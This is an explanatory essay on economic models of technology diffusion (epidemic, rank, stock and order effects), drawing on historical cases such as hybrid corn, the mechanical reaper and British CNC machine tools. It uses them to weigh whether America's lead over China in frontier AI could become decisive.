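# How technologies spread, and whether a lead in frontier AI can become decisive

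## What diffusion, a lead and a decisive advantage are

In late 2026, American companies make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best Chinese models have trailed them by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an index kept by the research group Epoch AI. People who follow the field disagree about how much this lead matters. Some call it trivial, because rivals soon gain the same capabilities and because firms and armies take years to absorb any new tool. Others think it could decide the balance of power between the two countries. President Donald Trump expressed that belief when he said "whoever wins AI wins", as reported by Reuters and quoted in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

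The dispute is part of an older subject in economics called diffusion, which is the spread of a technology after its first use. Economists have studied diffusion in cases from steam power to computers.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, makes a longer case for high stakes. Anthropic put the American lead at several months or more. It expects that when a new model brings a new military ability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government controlling the model can field that ability "in weeks, not years". A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, started from a similar gap but concluded that it means almost nothing militarily, since armed forces need years to turn AI into an advantage in battle. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, answered Anthropic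 about two weeks after its paper came out, in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He wrote that technologies of this kind have taken decades to spread through economies and militaries.

These writers disagree about how fast users can put a new model to work, which is separate from how fast a rival can build one. They don't dispute the size of the gap.

### Making a technology and using it

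Somebody invents a technology by making it work for the first time. Other producers may then catch up, meaning they learn to make something as good. Firms, people or governments may also adopt the technology, meaning they start to use it, whoever made it.

AI is more widely used in Singapore than in the United States, though Singapore has built no model as good as the American ones. The Cipher Brief cites figures from Stanford University's AI Index that put AI adoption at 61 percent in Singapore and 28 percent in the United States, which ranked 24th in the world. Yet every model at the frontier since 2023, by Epoch AI's measure, has come from the United States. Singapore doesn't need its own frontier model to use one, since a bank there can use an American model on the day the developer releases it. The adoption figures don't measure how much each person uses AI, so the ranking is a rough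 guide, but it is enough to show that the country with the best models need not be the one using AI most.

Writers use the word "diffusion" for both processes. When Ding writes that AI will diffuse slowly, he means adoption. So does a commentator in Asia Times who contrasts invention with diffusion and summarises the contest as America building AI while China deploys it. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), a simulation study for the American research organisation RAND, Tobias Sytsma by contrast uses the word for the leader's technology reaching the follower, which is one of the forces that shrink a lead. Slow adoption makes a lead worth less while it lasts, but slow catching up makes it last longer.

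Anthropic also treats the processes as separate. It ranks model capability as the most important front in the competition with China, but concedes that China could make up for weaker models by putting them to use faster and more effectively.

Adoption of a technology usually follows an S-curve. The share of eventual users who have adopted it grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people remain to join. The number of new users each year therefore rises to a peak and then falls, even while the total keeps growing. The eventual users may not include everyone, because some people never want the technology or can never afford it.

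In *Models of Technology Diffusion*, Geroski (1999) treats this curve as the central fact of the field and surveys rival explanations for it. The most common is the epidemic model, in which potential users wait because they lack information about the technology. Its main competitor, which Geroski calls the probit model and others call the rank model, holds that firms want the technology at different times because their goals and abilities differ. Geroski also covers models in which a growing number of users first makes a technology respectable and later increases competition among them, and models in which adopters copy one another once one version has won out. All of these models can produce the same S-shaped curve, so we can't tell from its shape alone why people waited.

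The curve describes a population of users. Only a handful of producers are near the frontier, so catching up among them is better described by the date when a follower first matches a capability the leader already had.

How long adoption takes depends partly on the kind of technology. In the 1990s the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that spreads to most sectors of the economy, keeps getting better, and makes further inventions easier. Steam power, electricity and information technology are the standard examples. (Economists shorten the term to GPT, which is unrelated to the name of OpenAI's models.) Ding considers AI a general-purpose technology, and he bases his expectation of slow adoption on how earlier ones spread.

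### Frontier models, chips and copies

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that its developer sets by training it on data. A frontier model matches or beats the most advanced models of its time across a wide variety of tasks. This definition follows the wording of the safety commitments made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, but the term has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists several other definitions, some based on dangerous capabilities and some on the amount of computation used in training.

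Under the Seoul wording, a model can drop off the frontier without changing. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026. By mid-September it was ninth because American companies had released newer models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

Computing power, or compute, comes from specialised chips. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that developers gather these chips by the hundreds of thousands. Developers need them to train a model, and anyone who runs the model needs them too. A writer for the Modern War Institute compared a published model to a free recipe that organisations can't cook without their own kitchens. Compute therefore limits both developers trying to catch up and organisations trying to adopt AI.

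*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights anyone can download. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or modify the model without asking the developer, who cannot recall the copies. Publishing the weights does more to spread adoption than to help others catch up, because the chips, data and experience needed to train a better model do not come with them. This kind of adoption also happens in both directions between the United States and China. Ding notes, for example, that the American company Perplexity lets its subscribers use one of the Kimi models made by the Chinese company Moonshot.

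Distillation means training a "student" model to reproduce the behaviour of a stronger "teacher", usually by training it on the teacher's outputs. It costs less than training from scratch, and Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes it as well established and often legitimate. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, told the US Senate that there is strong evidence of Chinese companies distilling American models. The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency later issued a joint advisory alleging industrial-scale distillation campaigns. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress came from distillation.

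### A lead in what, and what follows from it

A lead is the margin between a leader and a follower, and it means little unless we specify what is being measured. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks people who speak of leading in AI which capabilities they mean, how large the lead is and how long it will last. Sytsma distinguishes gaps in model capability, deployment across the economy and computing infrastructure, and a follower can close one of these gaps while falling behind on another.

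Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, relies on that kind of separation. He thinks the United States' real advantage is its compute, rather than the few months by which its research leads. It has about nine times China's AI compute, a lead he measures in years, and could use those chips to run more experiments or put more AI to work even if the two countries' models were equally good. On this view, the United States could hold a strong position even if The Cipher Brief is right that a few months' edge in models counts for little.

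The size of the lead matters in practice because some people want to use part of it to slow AI development for safety. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that democracies can slow down by no more than their companies' lead over China. On a trip to Washington, Qian asked people who wanted a bigger lead how big would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

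Part of the trouble is that "ahead" can support three different claims, and they need different evidence.

One claim about a lead is that it is profitable. The leader earns more because customers pay extra for the best model, or buy more of it, in the months before rivals match it. This can be true even if each lead is short, because a company that keeps releasing better models can profit from a series of them. But a lead doesn't guarantee profit. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the most popular model on Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. Four of the six most-used models on the OpenRouter platform in April 2026 were Chinese, partly because of their low cost. OpenRouter handles only part of the market, but its users were evidently willing to use models that weren't the best.

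Another claim is that a lead lasts, meaning that the follower does not catch up within a stated period. A lead can last without growing. For example, if Chinese developers stayed half a year behind American ones until 2036, the lead would have lasted a decade but would still be only half a year.

The strongest claim about a lead is that it is decisive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a decisive strategic advantage, roughly a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Sytsma's economic counterpart, a decisive economic advantage, is a state in which the gap between leader and follower keeps causing itself to widen until the follower can no longer restore the balance. In a summary of *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he writes that this is "not the same as being ahead".

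A lasting lead can fall well short of a decisive advantage. A country that stayed six months behind the leader for ten years might still be rich, well armed and quite safe. In principle, a brief lead could also be decisive if the leader used it to do something that rivals could not undo.

In public argument, people easily slip from one claim to another. Trump, in his remark, goes from being ahead to winning. Anthropic is more careful. It thinks American policy could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 and calls that enormously advantageous, but it rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. In its favourable scenario, however, the lead attracts allies and talent, which enlarge the lead. If that cycle were strong enough, it would move a lasting lead toward a decisive one. Anthropic describes the cycle as part of a hypothetical future, which is not evidence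 of how strong it would be.

### The usual expectation, and why AI might break it

The default view from economic history is that leads erode. Rivals invest, imitate and shift resources toward whatever is working, while the leader finds each improvement harder to get. Sytsma's summary is that commanding technological leads have always eroded, including Britain's in machinery and America's in semiconductors. On this view, a head start in AI would benefit its holder for some years and then shrink.

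Unlike a steam engine, an AI system that can do AI research might help design its successor. Owning the best model would then help its developer reach the next one sooner, while followers were still copying the last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that this process, recursive self-improvement, has begun across the industry and has made AI advance drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. Sytsma's study also includes ways a lead could widen without self-improvement. For instance, a leader might learn from wider use of its models or spend its profits on more chips. He observes that the two camps have mostly argued from intuition, without a shared way to tell a temporary lead from one that reinforces itself.

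Ding allows that self-improvement could set AI apart from earlier general-purpose technologies, but he doubts that it would remove the delay while users adapt. His example is an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of the code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor machine-written work, and their main job became designing the conditions under which the AI agents operated. He argues that spreading changes like those through a whole economy or an army will take time. The experiment came before the acceleration that Amodei describes.

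## Epidemic models: adoption spreads by contact and information

Ding argues that AI will spread slowly. In an epidemic model, adoption takes time because users are waiting for information, and they adopt at different times because they learn about the technology at different times. Hall and Khan (2003) point out that this can produce an S-curve even if all consumers have the same tastes and the cost of the technology never changes.

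### From a broadcast to word of mouth

Suppose that people hear about a technology only from an outside source, such as a government leaflet or a television advertisement. Each year the source reaches a fixed share of the people who have not yet adopted, and they adopt at once. If x is the share of the population using the technology and a is the share of non-users reached each year, use grows at the rate

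dx/dt = a(1 − x)

If the leaflet reaches 10 percent of non-users a year, 10 percent of the population adopts in the first year, 9 percent in the second and 8.1 percent in the third. The number of new users falls from the start because fewer non-users remain each year, so the curve lacks the slow start of an S-curve. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Young, 2006) proved that this kind of model never produces a slow start, however much people differ in how quickly they act.

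Now suppose that there is no leaflet and people learn only from existing users. New adoption then depends on meetings between users and non-users, so it is proportional to the share of users multiplied by the share of non-users:

dx/dt = bx(1 − x)

The contact rate, b, is roughly the number of new users that each user brings in per year while almost nobody else has adopted. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to spread the word, and slow at the end because there are few people left to hear it. It is fastest when half the population has adopted. The solution is the logistic curve,

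x(t) = 1 / (1 + c·e^(−bt))

where c is the number of non-users per user at the start. Put another way, the ratio of users to non-users grows at the constant rate b.

For example, suppose 1 percent of a country's people use a technology and the contact rate is 0.5, so that early on every two users bring in about one more each year. Use reaches 10 percent after 4.8 years, 50 percent after 9.2 years and 90 percent after 13.6 years. The rise from 10 to 50 percent takes slightly less time than the rise from 1 to 10 percent.

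A second country follows exactly the same curve but starts two years later. The table compares the two.

| Years since the leader's start | Leader's use | Follower's use | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 10% | 4% | 6 |
| 9.2 | 50% | 27% | 23 |
| 10.2 | 62% | 38% | 24 |
| 13.6 | 90% | 77% | 13 |
| 18.4 | 99% | 97% | 2 |

The follower is two years behind throughout, but the gap in adoption is four times as large in year ten as in year five. An observer in year ten might conclude that the follower was failing, yet by year 18 the gap has almost gone. The leader keeps whatever it earned in the meantime. Over the whole period, its extra use adds up to about two years of use by the entire population, most of it in the middle years.

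Word of mouth can't begin without a first user. Bass (1969), a marketing scholar at Purdue University, dealt with this by combining the two sources of information:

dx/dt = (p + qx)(1 − x)

Here p is the influence of outside sources and q is the influence of existing users. *The Bass Model*, a technical note on the method, calls them the coefficients of innovation and imitation. If q is larger than p, the number of new buyers rises to a peak before it falls. Otherwise it falls from the start, as in the leaflet example.

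Even a weak outside source speeds up adoption. With p at 0.01 and q at 0.5, a country that starts with no users reaches 10 percent adoption after 3.7 years, 50 percent after 7.7 and 90 percent after 12. It reaches each level at least a year sooner than the country in the earlier example, even though that country started with 1 percent of its people using the technology.

Bass tested his model on first purchases of eleven consumer durables and found that it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. This accuracy makes the model useful for forecasting, but it is weaker evidence that buyers were copying one another, because other processes can produce a similar sales curve.

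### Hybrid corn and industrial machinery

The best-known early data come from American farms. Hybrid corn is grown from seed that breeders produce by crossing selected inbred lines, and it yielded about 15 to 20 percent more than the older varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted a logistic curve to the yearly percentage of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each of 31 states and 132 smaller districts.

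This reduced each area's history to three numbers. The "origin" was the date when hybrids reached 10 percent of their eventual share, the "slope" was the speed of adoption (b in the equations above), and the "ceiling" was the eventual share itself. Iowa had an origin of about 1936, a slope of 1.02 and a ceiling of 100 percent. Georgia had an origin of about 1948, a slope of 0.50 and a ceiling of 80 percent. An area with a slope of 1 goes from 12 to 88 percent of its ceiling in four years, and an area with a slope of 0.5 takes eight.

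The curves fitted closely, but Griliches warned against reading too much into the fit. He left out observations below 5 percent and above 95 percent of each ceiling, where percentage errors were likely to be large. He used the logistic to summarise the data and did not argue that it was better than other S-curves. According to Young, later work by Dixon found that Gompertz curves, which grow fastest before the halfway point, fitted the same data better.

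Griliches then asked why the three numbers differed between areas. Origins were late in the South mainly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing region, and good ones for the South did not appear until the mid-1940s, not because farmers there were slow to adopt. Seed companies generally went first to the areas with the densest corn planting, where they expected the most profit, so the commercial industry grew up in the Midwestern Corn Belt even though the key breeding advance came from Connecticut.

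Profit also helped explain the slopes. Because hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, farmers with good land gained more bushels per acre. With a 20 percent increase, a farm producing 50 bushels an acre would gain ten, while one producing 15 would gain three. Across the states, the yield before hybrids and the average corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the speed of adoption. The ceilings were lower where some farmers stood to gain nothing by switching.

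The contact rate in a pure epidemic model describes how people meet and talk, so the model doesn't easily explain why the corresponding number in Griliches's data depended on how much money farmers would make. Rank models start from that dependence on profit. Griliches still gave information a role, because he thought farmers would notice a large improvement sooner than a small one.

Griliches's data could not fully separate the effects of profit from those of social conditions. An index of living standards added nothing significant to his explanation of the differences between states. But in a later summary, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, Griliches (1960) acknowledged that poor people and poor corn land tended to be found in the same places. He also accepted that personality and education might influence which farmers adopted first, even if they mattered little for differences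 between regions.

Mansfield (1961), in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation*, found a similar pattern among industrial firms. He studied how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve important innovations after one firm had introduced each one. He assumed that the share of remaining firms adopting in any period depended on how many had already adopted, how profitable the innovation was and how much it cost to install. With some simplification, these assumptions also lead to a logistic curve.

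Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* reports that it took an average of five to ten years for half the firms in an industry to start using an innovation. Mansfield estimated how fast each innovation spread and found that profitability and installation cost accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in speed. Other factors he tried, such as how long the old equipment lasted, did not improve the explanation. These results rest on only twelve innovations and on data from major firms.

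### Where the epidemic model falls short

The simple model treats all non-users alike and assumes that anyone who hears about the technology will adopt it. The corn data contradict this. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, hybrid seed levelled off at roughly 30 to 60 percent of the acreage because it didn't pay on the poorer land, and giving farmers more information would not have changed that.

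The simple model also leaves out changes in the technology itself. Hall (2004), in *Innovation and Diffusion*, notes that experience with an innovation leads to improvements in it. Corn breeders, for example, kept replacing their hybrids with better ones. The older technology may improve too, as its makers respond to the competition. Metcalfe argues that the speed and ceiling of adoption can therefore change during adoption. He cites Geroski's observation that many real adoption curves rise fastest before the halfway point, whereas the logistic curve rises fastest at that point, and suggests that these changes may be why.

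A further difficulty is that news of a technology can travel much faster than its use. Iowa farmers who had heard of hybrid corn and bought some still planted it on only a small part of their land the first time. Mansfield later examined 30 American railroads that were replacing steam locomotives with diesels. These railroads knew about diesels because they were already running some, yet more than 70 percent took over eight years to complete the change, and a tenth took more than 14.

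Geroski's statement of the epidemic premise allows a partial answer, because the information that users lack includes what a technology does and how to use it, as well as the news that it exists. A farmer can read about a new seed in an afternoon but needs a growing season to see how it does on his own land. Such learning could explain a long delay after the news has spread, but it can't easily explain why some users never switch. A railroad might also keep its steam engines because they still work.

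### Telling the explanations apart

An S-shaped adoption curve alone can't show why people waited, so Young looked for differences in how adoption speeds up, especially near the beginning. He compared several explanations while allowing people to differ in almost any way.

Under contagion, people adopt a technology when they hear about it from a user or an outside source. Young showed that the percentage growth in the number of users must then fall continuously. If the number of users grew by 60 percent this year, it must grow by less than that next year. The number of new users each year can still rise for a time, because the smaller percentage applies to a larger base.

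Under social influence, which Young calls conformity, people may know all about a technology but wait until enough of their group has adopted it. Suppose that 2 percent of people adopt without any prompting. Another 1 percent will join once use reaches 2 percent, a further 3 percent once it reaches 3 percent, and a further 9 percent once it reaches 6 percent. Use then rises from 2 percent to 3, then 6, then 15. The growth rate climbs from 50 percent to 100 and then 150, a rise that contagion can't produce.

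In social learning, people wait for evidence that earlier adopters have done well. Optimists adopt without that evidence, and their results gradually persuade the sceptics. Adoption may slow at first, as fewer optimists remain and everyone else waits, then speed up as good results accumulate. It may also stop early if the sceptics are too hard to convince.

Young's equations for social learning also suggest how Griliches's findings on profit could hold even if people are waiting for information. If the average gain from a technology doubles, a sceptic needs to see only half as many adopters before adopting it too, so more profitable technologies should spread faster.

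In this test, percentage growth that speeds up is evidence against contagion, but percentage growth that slows down is compatible with all three explanations. Small errors in the data also matter most in the early part of the curve, which is why Griliches left the lowest observations out of his fits. Young recommends the test when researchers lack good data on individual adopters, and does not regard it as a substitute for such data.

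### What happens to a lead in use

Under the epidemic model, if two countries have the same ceiling, a lead in use eventually disappears without any special effort by the follower, because the leader runs out of people to convert while the follower still has many. Contact between the countries would speed this up, since the leader's users would act as an outside influence on the follower, like the one p represents in Bass's equation.

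A lower contact rate delays the process. On Griliches's fitted curves, Georgia reached 10 percent of its ceiling about twelve years after Iowa did, and half of its ceiling more than fourteen years after. Georgia's lag in years grew even as the gap in hybrid corn's share of acreage shrank. In 1948 nearly all of Iowa's corn was hybrid, compared with about 8 percent of Georgia's, a gap of roughly 90 percentage points. By 1952 Georgia's share was about 37 percent on the fitted curve, and the gap had shrunk to about 63 points.

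On the same curves, the gap between Iowa and Georgia never falls below 20 points, because Iowa's ceiling was 100 percent and Georgia's was 80. More contact with satisfied users would have brought Georgia to its ceiling sooner, but the remaining farmers needed a better reason to switch to hybrid corn. Griliches expected ceilings to rise when breeders produced better hybrids or the market for corn improved.

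## Rank models: adoption by those who gain most

Rank models assume that users differ in how much they stand to gain from a technology, as the corn farmers did. Even if everyone knows all about it, each user adopts it only when the gain exceeds the cost. As the cost falls or the technology improves, adoption moves down the ranking from those with the most to gain to those with the least.

### The reaper and the size of farms

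The economist Paul David used this idea in the 1960s to explain the slow spread of the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine for cutting grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick followed in 1834, yet American farmers bought few until the mid-1850s. According to *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper* (Rhodes, 2016), historians had usually attributed the rise in sales to the Crimean War, which limited Russian grain exports and raised the price of wheat. David argued that until then most American farms had been too small for a reaper to pay for itself.

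A reaper cost the same whether its owner cut ten acres or fifty, but it saved wages on every acre. Suppose that owning one costs C dollars a year in interest and wear, that it saves L days of labour per acre, and that a day's labour costs w dollars. A farm with S acres of grain gains by buying one if

S × L × w > C

The threshold is therefore C/(L × w) acres, which falls when machines become cheaper or wages rise. In the Midwest, railroad building drew workers away and pushed up wages relative to the price of a reaper. Farms were also growing as grain production moved west. An unsigned student paper, *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, gives David's estimates as later economists reported them. Around 1850 a farm needed about 46 acres of grain to justify a reaper, 21 more than the average farm had. By the mid-1850s the average farm was five acres short of the threshold.

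David turned the idea into a general theory in *A contribution to the theory of diffusion*, which he wrote in 1969 but which wasn't published in a journal until 2025. The theory explains how an S-curve can arise among fully informed people.

For example, suppose that the firms in an industry value a new machine at $100 on average. Their valuations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20, so about two-thirds of them value it at between $80 and $120. The price starts at $150 and falls by $10 a year, and each firm buys once the price is no higher than its own valuation. If F(p) is the share of firms that value the machine at less than p, the share using it is

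x = 1 − F(p)

| Year | Price | Share of firms using the machine | Average valuation among users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $150 | 1% | $156 |
| 2 | $130 | 7% | $139 |
| 4 | $110 | 31% | $123 |
| 5 | $100 | 50% | $116 |
| 6 | $90 | 69% | $110 |
| 8 | $70 | 93% | $103 |
| 10 | $50 | 99% | $100 |

The first $10 cut brings in fewer than 2 percent of firms and the fifth brings in 19 percent, because most firms sit near the middle of the bell curve. Since firms in this industry don't learn anything or copy each other, adoption would stop at 16 percent if the price stayed at $120. If the price dropped from $150 to $90 overnight, 69 percent of firms would own a machine the next day.

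Real buyers may also wait for a better price. Suppose a machine costs $120 today and will cost $110 next year, and the interest rate is 10 percent. A firm that would earn $15 a year from the machine indefinitely could buy now at a profit, since that income is worth $150 today. But waiting a year would save it $12 in interest and $10 on the price, which is more than the $15 it would forgo. Karshenas and Stoneman, in *Rank, Stock, Order and Epidemic Effects*, found signs of such waiting among British engineering plants, which were less likely to buy a new machine tool when its price was about to fall sharply. A fast fall in price therefore makes a technology worth buying for more firms but also gives them a reason to wait.

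The S-curve in this example could also come from an epidemic model. Young's test doesn't rule that out, because the percentage growth in users falls every year, as it would under contagion. Cabral, in *Equilibrium, epidemic and catastrophe*, suggests looking at how much each adopter uses the technology. In a rank model the heaviest users adopt first, so average use per adopter falls over time, like the valuations in the last column of the table. In a simple epidemic model, news reaches heavy and light users alike, so average use stays level.

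The test is harder to apply to a technology that becomes more useful as more people join, such as the fax machine. If all of its value comes from reaching other users, average use should rise and then fall in a rank model but keep rising in an epidemic one. Cabral found that pages per American fax machine rose and then fell in the years up to 1990, which favours the rank model. But fewer people probably shared each machine as prices fell, so pages per person may have kept rising, which would fit an epidemic model too.

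### Farmers who shared

David assumed that each farm bought a reaper for its own use. Olmstead (1975), in *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870*, sampled McCormick's sales ledgers and found that joint buyers bought 24 percent of the reapers sold in 1854 and 23 percent in 1859. Other farmers hired a machine or paid its owner to cut their grain. A McCormick advertisement of 1849 claimed that many buyers had earned back the price in one year by harvesting for their neighbours. An advertisement is weak evidence, but farmers' diaries also record sharing.

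On David's own figures, the average farm had about 25 acres of grain around 1850, so two average farms together would have passed the 46-acre threshold. If neighbours could share, the size of individual farms can't explain a twenty-year delay.

Olmstead emphasized changes in the reaper more than David, who had treated it as essentially finished in 1833. McCormick sold two reapers in 1840 and later admitted they were not very useful. Hussey's reaper clogged in damp grain. By the 1860s manufacturers were selling much better machines, including a "self-rake" model that needed one operator instead of two. Rhodes reports that McCormick's company later encouraged the belief that its founder had invented a working reaper in one step, because the legend helped sales.

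Olmstead also corrected two of the figures behind David's threshold, which raised the threshold by about 93 percent. In *The Diffusion of the Reaper* (1979), he called this the least important of his objections. But it makes the purchases harder to explain by individual farm size, since even fewer farms would have been large enough. In *Beyond the Threshold* (1995), Olmstead and Rhode examined a large body of records on early buyers and found that a surprising number were small farmers. They concluded that local markets and cooperative arrangements for reaper services had sped up adoption.

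These findings undermine the claim that a farm had to reach a certain size before a machine was worth using, but the machine still had to save its users more than it cost. When farmers share a machine, the relevant acreage is the total it cuts across their farms. If they can hire a reaper by the acre, even a small farm gains whenever the fee is less than the wages saved.

Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, tested the threshold model more strictly in Ontario. David had compared the threshold only with the average farm, but Pomfret used the whole distribution of farm sizes to predict how many reapers Ontario's farmers would own. His estimates followed the actual path of adoption. Improvements in the machine contributed most to adoption, followed by growth in the scale of farming and then by changes in wages and machine prices, which David had ranked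 first. Pomfret assumed that farmers never shared reapers, but he looked into sharing in Ontario and found nothing that invalidated his model.

Tractors provide a case that does not depend on farm size. *Technology diffusion* (Stokey, 2021) describes a study by Manuelli and Seshadri, who assumed that American farmers could rent tractor services in a competitive market. The price of tractors, adjusted for quality, fell fastest before 1920, when few farmers were buying. Wages stayed roughly flat until the mid-1930s, then rose sharply until the end of the Second World War, which made labour-saving machines more valuable. A model based on the costs of tractors, horses and labour fits the slow adoption well without assuming that farmers were ignorant of tractors.

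Those who would gain from a technology cannot always afford it, however. In *The Civil War as a Catalyst of Technological Change in Agriculture*, Olmstead observes that farmers typically bought machines in good years, when they had cash, because they could not borrow freely. Even a farm well above the threshold might have to wait for a good harvest.

### When one firm's adoption affects the next

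The models so far leave out rivalry between users. In David's theory, a farm saves the same amount on wages whether or not the farm next door also has a reaper. Economists in the 1980s asked what happens when a user's gain does depend on whether its rivals have adopted, and Karshenas and Stoneman sort their answers into stock effects and order effects.

A stock effect arises when each new user lowers the gain for everyone. Firms with the new machine produce more cheaply, so output rises and the price of the product falls. Suppose one of ten identical factories would gain $100 a year as the only user, and each additional user reduces every user's gain by $10. If the machine costs $75 a year, three factories adopt, because a fourth would bring the gain down to $70. When the cost falls to $65, a fourth adopts too. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1981 that adoption can spread out over time in this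 way even among identical, fully informed firms.

An order effect arises when a firm's place in the queue matters. Early adopters may take the best sites or hire the few workers who know the technology. Karshenas and Stoneman express the difference by writing a firm's yearly gain as

g(C, S, K)

where C stands for the firm's own characteristics, S for the number of firms that adopted before it, and K for the number using the technology now. K keeps rising after the firm has adopted, so a reward based on having few fellow users shrinks as others join. S stays fixed from the day of adoption, so a reward based on place in the queue can last.

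Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole pointed out in 1985 that if the earliest adopter earns the most, firms will race to be first. Suppose first place is worth $30,000 more than second. Each firm would rather buy slightly before its rival than come second, even if the machine is still expensive. With two firms, the race can push the first purchase so early that the extra cost uses up the whole $30,000, leaving the winner with no net gain from being first.

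Of the four effects, only stock and order effects reward a firm for adopting before its rivals. In a rank model, early adopters do well because they are the firms with the most to gain, and a firm with less to gain would lose money by buying at the same time. In an epidemic model, early adopters get extra years of use, but those years would be worth just as much if every rival had adopted just as early.

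These are rewards for using a technology early, which differ from the advantages of being first to sell it. McCormick, for instance, began manufacturing early but did not stay dominant. Olmstead puts McCormick's share of reaper and mower sales at 16 to 25 percent in the late 1850s and about 5 percent by 1870.

### A test on British machine tools

Karshenas and Stoneman tried to measure all four effects at once. They studied computer numerically controlled (CNC) machine tools, which cut metal by following a program. Their data came from a 1981 survey in which the University of Newcastle covered every plant it could identify in nine British engineering and metalworking industries. Of the 1,056 plants they analysed, 267 had adopted CNC tools between 1968 and 1980.

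They estimated the chance that a plant without the tools would adopt them at a given time, and looked for a different sign of each effect:

- **Rank:** plants with certain characteristics, such as a larger workforce, should adopt sooner.
- **Stock:** a plant should be less likely to adopt when many others already have.
- **Order:** a plant should hurry if many others are about to adopt, because waiting would cost it its place in the queue.
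- **Epidemic:** the chance of adoption should keep rising over time, even after allowing for everything else.

Rank effects were clear. Larger plants adopted sooner, and each extra hundred employees raised the chance of adoption at any given time by roughly 5 percent. Plants in growing industries also adopted sooner, and a high price slowed adoption. A plant's age, the size of its research staff and whether it belonged to a larger company made no significant difference.

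The estimated learning effect was also large. With all nine industries pooled and other things equal, a plant was about seven times as likely to adopt ten years after the tools appeared as after five.

Stock effects did not appear. Plants were more likely to adopt when more others had already adopted, the opposite of what a stock effect would produce. Order effects had weak support in the pooled data. But firms compete within an industry, so Karshenas and Stoneman repeated the analysis counting only adopters in each plant's own industry. The estimated order effect then had the wrong sign for 70 percent of plants. In the published article, Karshenas and Stoneman (1993) found strong evidence of rank and learning effects but little evidence of stock or order effects.

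The study provides stronger evidence for the effects of size and cost than for the effect of learning. The learning effect is any rise in the likelihood of adoption over time that the measured factors don't explain. Information passing between plants would produce such a rise, but so would steady improvement in the tools. Karshenas and Stoneman name the lack of supply-side factors, such as differences between versions of the technology, as the study's main omission. The stock result has a similar weakness, because existing users may spread information as well as compete. If the information encouraged adoption more than the competition discouraged it, it would hide a real stock effect.

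It is also hard to generalise from CNC tools. Karshenas and Stoneman describe them as a small technological change, unlikely to decide whether a plant survived, so rivals had little reason to race to adopt them. Only a quarter of the plants had adopted them by the end of the period, so competition among users may not yet have had much effect on their gains. The nine broad industries in the data show only roughly which plants compete with each other, and foreign rivals are left out.

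The survey also missed any plant that had closed before 1981. If late adopters had been driven out of business by then, the sample would understate the benefit of adopting early. Karshenas and Stoneman found that, among adopters, the date of adoption made no significant difference to whether a plant closed between 1981 and 1986. But in their figures, 29 percent of the plants without CNC tools closed in those years, compared with 19 percent of those with them. This may be only because adopters were larger and small plants tend to close more often, but going without the tools could also have contributed.

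### What each model predicts for a head start

Suppose firms in one country value a machine at $100 on average, as in the earlier example, and firms in a second country value it at $80 on average, with the same spread. As long as both countries face the same price and it falls by $10 a year, the second country follows the first country's adoption curve exactly two years later. The follower in the earlier word-of-mouth example was also two years behind, so an observer could not tell from the length of the delay alone which model applied.

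But if the price stops falling at $90, use stays at 69 percent in the first country and 31 percent in the second. Under the epidemic model the second country would still catch up by word of mouth, but under the rank model it stays behind until the machine gets cheaper or better, or its firms have more to gain.

| | Epidemic model | Rank model |
|---|---|---|
| Why the leader adopts first | It hears about the technology sooner | It has more to gain |
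| What closes the gap in use | Information reaches the follower | Cost falls, quality rises or the follower's gain grows |
| What the follower can do | Increase contact with users, run demonstrations | Subsidise purchases, share equipment, improve conditions for use |
| When the gap can last | The follower has little contact with users, or a lower ceiling | The follower's gain stays below the cost |

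Under the rank model, the follower's firms may be right to wait, whereas under the epidemic model they are missing out on a technology that would already be profitable. Stokey notes that wages vary far more between countries than the cost of capital does, so a labour-saving machine can be profitable in a rich country years before it is in a poor one. She adds that a technology usually gets better and cheaper as more people use it. The leader's firms therefore buy the expensive early versions, which helps bring the price down to a level that suits the follower.

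Order effects would change this. If firms in the first country had already hired most of the engineers who could run the machine, firms in the second would gain less from it than their wages and size would suggest. Some would still adopt it if the price fell, but they would have to train engineers before it was worth as much to them as to firms in the first country.

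## How to measure a lead: gap, lag and catch-up time

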